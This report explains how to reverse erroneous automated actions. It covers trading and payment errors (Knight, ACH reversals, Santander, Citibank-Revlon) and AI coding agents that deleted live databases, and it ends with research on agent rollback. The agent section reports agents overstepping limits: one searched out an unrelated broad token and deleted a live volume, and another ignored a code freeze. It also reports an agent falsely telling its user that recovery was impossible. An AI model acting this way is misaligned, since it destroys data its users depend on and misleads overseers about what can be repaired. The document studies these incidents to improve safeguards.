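Such a limit has to include orders that the firm has sent but the market has not yet filled, which Knight's position limits did not include. Suppose a firm with a $2 million limit holds $1.8 million in shares and has another $300,000 in unfilled buy orders. Its position is below the limit but will reach $2.1 million if those orders all fill, so the system should already be refusing new purchases.

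Knight had a price limit that prevented orders from going more than 9.5% beyond the best available price. It did not cover the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and the limit exempted such orders.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used weekend test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system and added the test data to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons.

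Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The Market Access Rule appears to remain in force. *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2026), a guide from the compliance company DFIN, still describes the rule's purpose as reducing erroneous trades.

A company that lets software or an AI model pay invoices could use the same two controls. One would compare the total paid with the total approved, and the other would stop all payments once the total paid in an hour passed a set amount. Both should run outside the payment program so that a fault in that program cannot switch them off.

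## Reversing a batch of wrong payments

Knight could not cancel most of its trades, but a company that pays the wrong people may have a limited right to take the money back. In the United States, companies pay most wages and many suppliers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network for bank transfers sent in batches. For five banking days after the money from a wrong batch moves between banks, the sender can submit a second batch to withdraw the same amounts from the same accounts. The same rules apply whether a clerk, a payroll program or an AI agent sent the payments.

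### How an ACH reversal works

The network's rule-making association permits reversals only for certain errors. Under Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, a sender can reverse a payment that:

- duplicates an earlier one
- went to the wrong recipient
- was for the wrong amount
- took money earlier than intended, or paid it later than intended
- paid a departing employee who also received the money by cheque.

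Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) states that "Failure to fund is not an error", so an employer that pays its staff and then finds itself short of money can't reverse the wages. Fraud isn't a permitted reason for a reversal either. Nacha's *ACH Risk Management Proposals 2023* (2023) would have added it, but the 2024 guidance still limits reversals to specific errors.

A sender can reverse a whole file or batch with a reversing file, or a single payment with a reversing entry. Training slides from Macha, a payments association, compare the requirements for the two methods.

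| Requirement | Reversing file | Reversing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Send within five banking days of settlement | Yes | Yes |
| Send within 24 hours of discovering the error | Yes | No |
| Send a file with the correct payments | Yes, unless the error was a duplicate | No |
| Notify the recipient | No | Yes |

Stockman Bank's *Reversals* and *ACH Reversals*, a guide from the payments company Increase, both give the 24-hour limit for reversals in general. A sender should therefore assume it has 24 hours unless its bank confirms otherwise.

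Each reversal carries the word "REVERSAL" in place of the original description, such as "PAYROLL". The payment type, the sender's identification number and the amount must match those of the original payment, so the sender can't take back only part of it. If an employee should have received $2,000 but received $2,100, the employer withdraws the full $2,100 and then pays $2,000.

The withdrawal may fail because, as Increase points out, a reversal is a regular transfer, which the recipient's bank can return. The bank does not have to process a reversal that would overdraw the account, or one to a closed account. If the bank returns it for insufficient funds, the sender can try again within the original five days, according to *Payments Pulse* (2021), a newsletter from The Clearing House, one of the network's operators. The sender's bank can also ask the recipient's bank to return the payment,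 but that bank can refuse.

Recipients need protection too, because a reversal takes money from their accounts without their permission. If a sender reverses a payment for a reason the rules don't allow, a consumer has about 60 days to dispute the withdrawal, but a business has only two banking days. Nacha can impose its heaviest penalties for wilful or reckless violations that involve at least 500 payments, or several payments totalling at least $500,000. The fine can reach $500,000 per occurrence, and Nacha can direct the bank to suspend the sender.

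### A payroll sent twice

Suppose an employer pays 400 people $2,000 each, a total of $800,000. On Wednesday its payroll program sends the bank a file of payments due on Friday. The connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives, so the program sends the file again under a new batch number. The bank accepts both files, and on Friday everyone receives $4,000.

1. At 10 a.m. on Monday, a clerk compares the bank statement with the approved payroll and finds that $1.6 million has left the account. The clerk stops the program and uses the action log to identify the second batch. The two batches contain the same names and amounts, and reversing both would leave the staff unpaid.
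2. At 3 p.m. the employer sends a reversing file with 400 withdrawals. It doesn't need a correcting file, because the first batch paid everyone the right amount. It also emails the staff. The rules don't require this for a whole file, but the warning gives people a chance to leave the extra money in their accounts.
3. On Tuesday, 340 withdrawals succeed and recover $680,000. The other 60 accounts hold too little, and the banks have returned those withdrawals by Thursday morning.
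4. The employer tries those 60 again on Thursday, so that the withdrawals reach the banks by Friday, the last permitted day. It notifies each employee again. Another 25 succeed and recover $50,000.
5. The remaining 35 employees still owe $70,000. The employer has to ask them for it, perhaps in instalments, and check what the law allows before deducting anything from their wages.

The employer recovered about 91% of the money within a week. If the clerk had compared the figures only at the end of each month, the five-day deadline would probably have passed before anyone noticed the error. This is a good reason to compare payments with the bank statement every day.

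The withdrawals are easy to create. Treasury Software's *About ACH Reversals*, a help page for a payments program, explains how to select the incorrect payments and create their reversals together. But the reversing file needs its own idempotency key, as any refund does, because a second copy would withdraw wages people had earned.

### Why the accounts keep the mistake

The employer now has to correct its books. The duplicate payroll has to stay in them because $800,000 left the bank. If the employer deleted the entry, the books would disagree with the bank statement, and they would not explain the money that later came back.

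Accountants instead add a compensating entry, also called a reversing entry. Unlike an ACH reversing entry, which moves money, this one only changes the books. It removes the second $800,000 from wages and records it as money the employees owe.

| Day | Record | Wages expense | Bank balance | Owed by employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | Payroll | +$800,000 | −$800,000 | |
| Friday | Duplicate payroll | +$800,000 | −$800,000 | |
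| Monday | Reversing entry | −$800,000 | | +$800,000 |
| Tuesday | First withdrawals | | +$680,000 | −$680,000 |
| Friday | Second withdrawals | | +$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| | Total | $800,000 | −$870,000 | $70,000 |

The wages total is now correct, and the last column shows how much the employer still has to collect. An auditor can follow the error from the first record to the last. Deleting entries would also make a theft easier to hide, so many accounting programs don't let users delete posted entries.

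Keeping the original entry matters even more when an error is corrected in a later month. The company may already have reported the earlier month's figures to its owners or its bank, and deleting the entry would change them without explanation. A reversing entry shows what the company originally reported and when it corrected the figure.

### Stopping the second copy

The payroll program had batch numbers, but it gave the second copy of the batch a new number, so a search for repeated numbers would have found nothing. An idempotency key has to stay the same every time the program sends the same payment. The program could build the key from the employee's number and the pay period. A bonus for the same period would need a different key, or the program would block it as a duplicate.

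A key for each employee works better than one for the whole batch. Suppose the program sends the payments one at a time and the connection drops after 250 of them. If the program retries with a single key for the batch, the bank might ignore the whole request and leave 150 people unpaid. With individual keys, the bank ignores the 250 repeats and makes the other 150 payments.

An ACH file includes control totals for the number of payments and their combined value. The bank can reject a file whose contents don't match these totals, such as one that lost some payments on the way. Both copies of the payroll would pass this check because each one adds up correctly to $800,000. To catch the duplicate, the employer has to compare the total of all the files for that pay period with the payroll its manager approved.

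A delay before release gives these checks time to work. Treasury Software advises anyone who has just sent a wrong file to contact the bank immediately, since stopping a file is usually easier than reversing it. The employer could allow time to stop a wrong file by holding every batch for two hours, much as accounting software holds a mismatched invoice. A payroll that is ready on Wednesday for payment on Friday can wait that long. But the delay is useful only if a person or a program checks the batch before it is released.

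Other checks are meant to catch wrong account numbers. Hillcrest Bank's *2026 ACH Basics Reference Guide* (2026) describes the prenote, an optional zero-dollar entry that tests whether an account number is valid. The sender can make the first real payment from the third banking day after the prenote settles, unless the recipient's bank has returned the prenote or sent a correction. A prenote would not have prevented the duplicate payroll, because all the account numbers were right.

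### Santander's duplicate payments

Santander made the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale on Christmas Day 2021, when it sent 75,000 duplicate payments totalling £130 million, an average of roughly £1,730 each. According to Harty, the money came from Santander's own reserves, not its business customers' accounts.

The customers therefore lost nothing, but the bank had no American reversing file for recovering the money. It worked through the recipients' banks and also had to approach some people directly, according to American Banker's *Santander races to recoup $175M mistakenly paid out to U.K. accounts*. These reports appeared within a week of the error, too early to show how much the bank would get back.

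Santander might have caught the error by comparing the total it was about to pay out with the total it had taken from its customers. The payments were £130 million higher. The bank attributed the error to a scheduling issue, which leaves it unclear whether any such check was in place.

### Citibank and Revlon's lenders

Citibank made a larger error in August 2020, when it meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent about $900 million. The fullest account is in *Citibank v. Brigade* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2022).

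Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan that Revlon had taken out in 2016. On 11 August 2020, some lenders were exchanging their share for a new loan, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest due so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank.

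Flexcube sent money out by default. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to enter the internal account in three fields, "PRINCIPAL", "FRONT" and "FUND", as the bank's manual stated. They filled in only the first. Citibank's procedure required three people to review the payment, but all of them believed that one field was enough.

Before the money left, Flexcube displayed a warning: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." The employee clicked yes to continue, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The warning did not give an amount or mention the principal, so it would have looked the same for a correct payment.

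A better screen would have shown that $901.8 million was about to leave the bank when Revlon had supplied only enough for the $7.8 million of interest, and could have blocked the payment until someone explained the difference. A fourth reviewer with the same misunderstanding would have added little. An AI reviewer that saw only the staff's description of the payment would also have added little, because the staff had wrongly confirmed by email that the principal was staying in the bank.

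Citibank found the error at about 9 a.m. the next day through a routine comparison of the previous day's payments. At first its staff blamed a software fault. They began asking for the money back at 2:25 p.m., and lenders returned about $385 million. Ten investment managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

They had a strong financial reason to refuse. Revlon seemed to be deeply insolvent, and its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Returning the money would have meant exchanging $500 million in cash for loans worth perhaps $100–150 million.

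### The 2021 judgment and the 2022 appeal

New York law normally requires people to return a mistaken payment unless they have relied on it in a way that would make repayment unjust. Under an exception called discharge for value, a creditor who receives money in payment of a debt can keep it if the creditor did nothing to mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake.

In 2021, a federal district court ruled that this exception protected the managers. Each lender had received what Revlon owed it, to the cent. The judge thought it reasonable to believe that the payment was deliberate, partly because such a large error by a sophisticated bank seemed very unlikely.

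Errors of this size are less rare than they seem. A lawyer who worked on a brief for the appeal found public reports of five mistaken transfers since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). The brief argued against putting finality ahead of fairness.

In September 2022, the appeal court overturned the judgment and sent the case back to the district court. It gave two reasons. The loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders were not yet entitled to the money. They had also seen enough warning signs that a careful investor with something to lose would have asked about the payment:

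- Citibank had not told the lenders to expect early repayment, as the loan agreement required.
- Revlon did not appear to have nearly $1 billion.
- Revlon could have bought back much of the debt for far less than its full value.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had tried to avoid having to repay the loan early.

A call to Citibank or Revlon would have established whether the payment was a mistake, but none of the ten managers made one. The managers argued that they should not have to wonder whether a payment was theirs. The court answered that the exception had never protected people who had notice of a mistake, and that the test did not depend on what each manager sincerely believed. Six of the ten had not known about the extra money until Citibank asked for it back, so it is hard to argue that they relied on it.

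Citibank found its mistake within a day but waited more than two years for this ruling. Until then, it had recovered only about 43% of the principal, from recipients who returned the money voluntarily. Court orders stopped the managers from spending the disputed money before the trial. An employer trying to recover $2,000 from each of 35 people could hardly afford to seek similar orders.

The simplest remedy is to agree on reversal before any money moves. Since the 2021 judgment, hundreds of loan contracts have included "Revlon blockers", clauses that require lenders to return mistaken payments. ACH rules also allow reversals of mistaken payments for wages and suppliers' bills, but a reversal can't recover money that the recipient has already spent.

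### Payments that are final in seconds

Instant payments leave senders little time to correct a mistake. FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, completes a transfer within seconds at any hour. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the sender cannot cancel it. The sender's bank can request a return, but the recipient's bank doesn't have to agree.

The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation requires banks to deliver an instant transfer in euros within ten seconds. Banks in the euro area have had to accept these transfers since January 2025 and offer them since October 2025. The payments industry's own rules let the sender's bank request the return of a duplicate within ten banking days. Unlike an ACH reversal, the request does not itself withdraw the money, and the recipient may have to consent to the return.

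The payroll example shows why instant payments call for stricter checks. If each successful ACH reversal costs $5 to handle, the employer loses $70,000 in duplicate wages it doesn't recover and spends $1,825 on the 365 reversals, for a total of $71,825. With instant payments, if half of the employees return the money when asked, the employer loses $400,000 and spends $1,000 on handling the repayments.

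A check that costs $50 per batch and catches every duplicate would therefore pay for itself if more than about one in 1,400 ACH batches, or one in 8,000 instant batches, were duplicates. The employer should check instant batches even if duplicates are very rare, and should be more cautious about letting new software or an AI agent release them without approval.

The European rules require banks to compare the recipient's name with the account number before payment and warn the sender if they don't match. Businesses can opt out of this check when they submit payments in a batch, where a systematic error could do the most damage. The check also won't detect duplicates, because the second payment goes to the right person. Customers can ask their bank to set a maximum per instant payment or per day, which limits the loss from one large error or many small ones.

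An employer that uses instant payments can still prepare payroll on Wednesday, check it on Thursday and release it on Friday morning. It can also pay ten people first and compare the result with the approved payroll before paying the rest. If the program pays people twice, the employer then has to recover $20,000 instead of $800,000.

### The case for finality

People who receive money benefit when the payment is final. If the buyer of an $8,000 car could reverse the payment for five days, the seller would have to keep the car until then or risk losing both the car and the money. An employee who pays the rent on Friday also needs to know that Friday's wages won't be reversed on Tuesday.

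A broad right of reversal would also invite abuse. A buyer could claim that a payment was a mistake after receiving the goods, and a failing employer could take back its workers' wages to pay other debts. Making payments final also leaves the cost of an error with the sender, who is usually best placed to prevent it.

These arguments are much weaker when the recipient has no claim to the money. An employee who receives the same wages twice has given nothing in return for the second payment, and the company's mistake is usually easy to see. The recipient can still suffer if they have spent the money on something they would not otherwise have bought, or if the withdrawal causes another payment to fail. A fair procedure can allow for this through notice and repayment in instalments.

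## AI agents that deleted company databases

An AI agent is a model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, for example by running commands on a database. Many companies use agents to write and repair software, and some of these agents have deleted live data. Deleted data is in one respect easier to recover than a wrong payment, because no recipient has to agree to return it. The company only needs a copy that the agent did not also delete.

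### A false answer about recovery at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes software from instructions in plain English. About nine days into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

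Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change. According to SaaStr's website, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and Replit's software did not enforce it. The app also used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so a destructive command during development could affect live data.

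The agent then replied that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

Replit had offered this kind of recovery for two months. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes how each checkpoint saved the state of the database along with the code, and how the history went back up to about seven days. Replit's documentation, which The Stack (2025) quoted, also listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, but the agent had no access to that documentation. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a Replit spokesperson explains that the agent hallucinated, generating a false answer with no basis, and that Replit has since made it search the documentation first.

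Better documentation makes an agent's answer more likely to be correct, but the agent still generates that answer rather than reading it from the system. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. After a deletion, the database's own log shows staff what is gone, and the hosting company's list of backups, with their times, shows what they can restore. A company should also write its recovery instructions in advance and keep them where staff can read them without asking the agent.

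A reported deletion can also be a false alarm. In May 2026, a customer of Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, posted a complaint titled *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026). Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed both changes marked "Discarded", so neither had taken effect. The customer never confirmed this. If the bot was right, restoring an old backup would have replaced good data with older data.

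The system's records also have to be clear. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Meirelon describes deleting storage on Railway and receiving a message that the deletion had succeeded, although Railway kept the storage for another 48 hours. Because it still appeared in the list, Meirelon concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. A message such as "queued for deletion, restorable until 14:00 on Thursday" would have prevented the confusion.

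After the incident, Replit separated testing databases from live ones and began building a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. A company can enforce one by removing the agent's write access to the code and the database until the freeze ends.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of Cursor, a program for writing code, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane.

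1. The agent found that a credential in the staging environment did not match, and chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
2. It searched for an API token, a code that gives a program access to a service. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live data.
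4. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, along with the backups stored in it.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, so no escalation could have shortened T in the damage formula enough to matter. PocketOS could have limited the damage only by preventing the deletion or making it reversible.

PocketOS's token covered its whole Railway account, which was far too broad for the token's purpose. Crane claimed that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project or environment, but accepts that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Even a project token might not have been narrow enough, because PocketOS presumably had to manage the domains of its live service. It needed a token that could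 only change domains. Railway's list includes limits on where a token works, but mentions limits on particular actions only for outside apps that a user authorises.

Railway's system also did not ask for confirmation. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command from a program took effect immediately. Railway had built the route for programs to run scripts that engineers write and test in advance, not for an agent that chooses its commands as it works.

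The mistake became an emergency because the backups were lost too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Backups stored in the same place as the original can help when someone corrupts a few records, but not when the whole volume disappears. The newest backup that Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment records at Stripe, a payments company. These outside records served as a makeshift action log, but they did not match the restored database, which was missing PocketOS's newest customers even though Stripe was still billing them.

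### Conflicting reports of what came back

Early reports treated three months of data as lost. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) described the loss as permanent, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data. Both relied on what Crane had written before the recovery.

On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back online with all its data. No outside party seems to have checked the recovery, but Crane had good reason to complain if anything was missing.

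The data survived because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. Railway's customers had no control over these copies, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway had still not told Crane whether it could recover anything. According to Abdelwahab, the command had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Because Crane did not know whether the data could be recovered, the backups were of little help on Saturday morning, when customers were at the desk.

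Railway had received a warning eleven days earlier, on 13 April, when a customer used the same command to fix a fault and deleted the wrong volume, which held live data. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The reply did not mention disaster backups. Railway's system later marked the request as solved because nobody had added to it.

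The request does not mention an AI agent, so the weakness was just as dangerous when a person in a hurry used the software. The employee's answer, like the New Zealand ministry's "working as intended", was correct about how the software worked but did not address whether it should work that way. An escalation log like the one proposed for the ministry might have alerted an engineer to the fault before PocketOS lost its data.

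### Who was responsible

Crane blamed his suppliers. He pointed out that he had used one of the most capable models available, with explicit safety rules, in a product whose maker advertised protection against destructive commands. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane published this reply and treated it as a confession, but it has the same weakness as the Replit agent's claim about recovery. The model generated it after the event, in response to an angry question, so it may not describe what caused the deletion, and the record of the command is better evidence.

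Railway emphasises that the agent had a valid token and chose to delete a volume nobody had asked it to delete. The company also concedes that it was responsible for fixing the lack of an undo option and the confusing choice of tokens. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Others blamed PocketOS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to live systems. One Railway customer thought that anyone who did not leave a key in a random file should be fine (sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). Crane said nobody gave the agent the token for this task. But PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway.

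Any one of the three companies could have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept its own backup, Cursor could have blocked the command, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Delaying deletions is probably the most valuable control because one change protects every Railway customer, including those who don't know they need it. Railway announced such a delay a week later in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

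### Newer models and newer cases

Similar accidents have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026) describes one from July 2026 in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands freely. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the site's design.

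For this comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions, which omitted two of the tables. The developer lost user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, but recovered part of the data from backups.

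The command, "migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison, and a filter that looked only for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let it through. The agent did stop and report the damage without being asked, so the developer could start repairing it early.

In a similar incident in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were links to live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 of those files. It also destroyed the file history stored on the same computer, so the developer could see the names of thousands of files but not recover their contents.

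| Date | Agent | What it deleted | How it reached live data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit's agent | A database of executives and companies | One database served for testing and live use | Recovered |
| April 2026 | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | A storage volume and its backups | An account-wide token in a file | Full, according to Railway |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | The contents of 22 tables | A direct connection with full rights | Partial |
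| September 2026 | Claude Code | 48,218 files and their history | Links from a test copy to live files | Not reported |

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a fifth, possibly more costly case, involving an agent with access to a production server.

The evidence for these cases is thin. The July and September reports each rest on a single Reddit post, and the developer has since deleted the September one. Nobody has published how many agents work on live systems without incident, so the cases can't show whether newer models make such mistakes more or less often. They do show that better models have not removed the need for protection. In the four cases in the table, the agent had access to live data while doing development work.

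### Limiting what an agent can destroy

The first protection is to give the agent credentials that work only on a test database. If the agent then mistakes the live database for the test one, it gets an error message and does no damage. Written rules are not a substitute, since Lemkin's warnings, Crane's safety rules and the September developer's instructions all failed, as Penrose's ban on invented transactions had. The company should also keep other credentials out of files the agent can read, because PocketOS's agent searched for one.

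An agent that needs live data to investigate a fault can often manage with read-only access, but some services don't provide this. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) reports that the credentials for Prisma's own hosted databases can't be made read-only or limited to certain tables. A company using such a service could give the agent a separate copy of the database, with customers' personal details removed.

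Delayed deletion protects against mistakes that credentials don't prevent. When someone deletes a volume, the system hides it and schedules the actual deletion for later, so that anyone who notices the mistake can cancel the deletion. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab shows that Railway's code deleted a volume immediately if either the instruction to delay or certain details of the request were missing. A safer design would delay every deletion unless someone with special authority asked for it to be immediate.

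The delay also has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices open. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company that rarely uses a database may need a week or more. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't help when the agent empties the tables inside one, as Claude Opus 5 did. Recovering from that requires a backup or a log of changes.

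At least one backup should therefore be in a separate account that the agent cannot access with its token or any other credentials. The account should be configured so that nobody can delete a backup before a set date. The file history that the agent destroyed in September would have survived if the developer had kept a second copy online.

A restore drill tests whether the backups work. Staff load the latest backup into an empty database, check that recent records are present, and note how long the restore took. A drill at PocketOS would have shown that its latest usable backup outside the volume was three months old. The people who would handle a real emergency should run the drill, using the written instructions and no help from the agent.

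A person should confirm the few deletions that a company can't delay, using a channel the agent doesn't control. Crane's suggestions included making the user type the volume's name, but an agent that can send the delete command can usually send the name too. A message to a manager's phone is safer. It should state that the volume holds the live bookings and when someone last added to it, because an identification number alone would be as uninformative as the warning that Citibank's staff clicked through. Such requests also have to be rare. One reader of Tom's Hardware observed that many people set their agents to confirm everything automatically.

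For routine tasks, a company can let the agent decide what needs doing but leave the action to an ordinary program. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew he recommended this for jobs such as deleting dormant accounts. The program uses fixed credentials, follows known steps, and records who ran it and what changed. It can also save an "undo file" with the original values, which allows a one-step reversal.

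### What a restore erases

Restoring a whole database also erases correct later entries, as in the PostgreSQL example, so a busy company can lose a lot of work. Suppose an agent deletes 300 of a car rental firm's 2,000 bookings at 2 p.m., and staff notice at 4 p.m. By then, customers have made 40 new bookings and cancelled 10 old ones that the agent had not deleted. If the firm restores the database to its state at 1:59 p.m., the 300 bookings return, but the 40 new ones disappear and the 10 cancelled ones become active again.

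A more careful repair takes longer but keeps the afternoon's work:

1. Staff stop the agent and, if the business can bear it, pause new bookings.
2. They restore the 1:59 p.m. version as a second database, leaving the live one in place.
3. They use the action log to list the 300 bookings that the agent deleted.
4. They copy only those bookings into the live database.

Some of the 300 may conflict with the new bookings. If the system showed a car as free because its booking had vanished, another customer may have reserved it at 3 p.m. No program can decide which customer should get the car, so these cases become exceptions for a person to settle.

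If the agent had deleted every booking, staff would instead start from the restored copy and add the later changes from the log, emails and payment records. PocketOS probably had to combine records in a similar way twice. It first added rebuilt bookings to a three-month-old copy, and then had to reconcile the result with the data Railway recovered.

Replit's system supports part of this repair. Soto explains that a user can open an earlier checkpoint as a separate copy and test it before replacing the current version. But Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* warns that a rollback removes all later changes to the app. By default, a rollback does not change the database, and restoring the live database requires a separate procedure. If a user restores only the code, it may no longer match the database, for example because it expects a table that has since changed.

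A Replit rollback also returns the agent's memory and conversation to the earlier point, so the agent has no record of its mistake and might repeat it. Before rolling back, staff should save the conversation and the action log somewhere the rollback won't affect, and change whatever allowed the mistake.

### Commercial rewind products

Some companies now sell tools for undoing agents' mistakes. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature that takes snapshots of systems its software already monitors. According to IT Brew, the feature can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and stored code.

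Rubrik's general manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, acknowledged that bank transfers and other one-way transactions are harder to undo, as are actions in systems outside the company's control. Both require compensating actions instead. The feature also depends on existing snapshots, so it can't restore a database that nobody connected to it.

These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and IT Brew reports no recovery times or failure rates. Replit tells users in its documentation that they "never have to worry about losing your work", but on the same page it warns about the changes a rollback removes. Lemkin's recovery is better evidence because it happened in a real emergency, but it is one case. Researchers who build undo systems for agents have published measurements, which are more useful for comparing methods.

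A company can test a rewind product before buying it. On a copy of its system, it lets an agent delete some records and change others while an employee enters new ones. It then runs the rewind and counts how many of the damaged records were restored and how many of the employee's new records remain. A product that restores everything the agent touched but loses the employee's work may still be worth having, provided the company knows about that limitation before it needs to use the product.

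## Research systems that undo an AI agent's actions

Few researchers have built ways to undo what an AI agent does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 (6%) offered any form of rollback. Some of the 27 restore only the agent's own memory, and others compensate for a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues think reversing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, is rarer still. The survey covers a selection of the literature, so the 6% is a rough guide.

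### How Robust Agent Compensation works

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe software that sits between an agent and its tools. The model chooses what to do, while RAC keeps the log and carries out any repair. Like a saga, it compensates for steps already completed. But an agent decides its next step as it goes, so a developer can't write the repair for every possible sequence in advance. RAC works out the sequence from its log instead:

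1. Before a tool runs, RAC logs the call and its inputs and marks the entry as pending.
2. If the tool succeeds, RAC adds the result and marks the entry as completed.
3. If the tool reports an error, RAC marks the entry as failed and judges whether the fault is temporary. If it is, RAC tries again, waiting between attempts.
4. If that doesn't work, RAC asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job, and tries it.
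5. If that fails too, RAC works out from the log which actions depended on which, and runs the compensating actions with the dependent ones first.
6. It gives the agent a summary of what happened, and the agent decides what to do next.

Perera and colleagues use the example of an agent booking a trip. It has booked a flight and a hotel when the car booking fails. With invented confirmation numbers, the log might look like this:

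| Tool call | Status | Saved result | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book flight | Completed | Confirmation F-381 | Cancel F-381 |
| Book hotel | Completed | Confirmation H-72 | Cancel H-72 |
| Book car | Failed | "No cars available" | None |

RAC first looks for another way to book a car. If it finds none, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer may still lose money, for example if the hotel charges a cancellation fee.

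The sequence of undo steps makes little difference here, but it can matter a great deal in other cases. Suppose an agent creates a customer account and then places an order in it. If the software deletes the account first, it may have no way to cancel the order.

To undo a flight booking, RAC has to identify the action that cancels it and the input that action needs, which is the confirmation number. A developer can specify these in the agent's settings, or the tool's maker can add them to the tool's description. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to infer them. Perera and colleagues relied on the language model in most of their tests, so their results depend partly on how accurate its inferences were.

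The design has two other limits. RAC compensates for everything the agent did in the task, although the traveller might prefer to keep the flight and hotel and take a taxi. The published algorithm also stops the rollback and reports an error as soon as one compensating action fails. If the hotel refused the cancellation, RAC would not then cancel the flight. It would be safer to continue with any action that doesn't depend on the failed one.

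### Tools with no known compensating action

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which has no "unprint" counterpart. If RAC treated a missing counterpart as an error, it would interrupt many harmless tasks.

The assumption is dangerous when a tool has real effects and no counterpart. Suppose an agent approves a £1,000 bill, sends the payment and then tries to record it in the accounts, but has no tool for requesting a refund. If recording the payment fails, RAC rolls back by cancelling the approval, but it skips the payment because it has found nothing that would offset it. The company's records now show the bill as unapproved and unpaid. If the summary describes the task as rolled back, an agent that tries again will pay a second £1,000.

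Perera and colleagues suggest that future versions could let the user decide such cases, or ask a language model whether the tool has side effects. It would be simpler to assume that every tool has side effects unless its developer has marked it as harmless. Developers would have to mark harmless tools, such as printing and searching, only once. RAC could then report the payment as "not reversed" and pass the case to a person as an exception.

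### SagaLLM's advance plans

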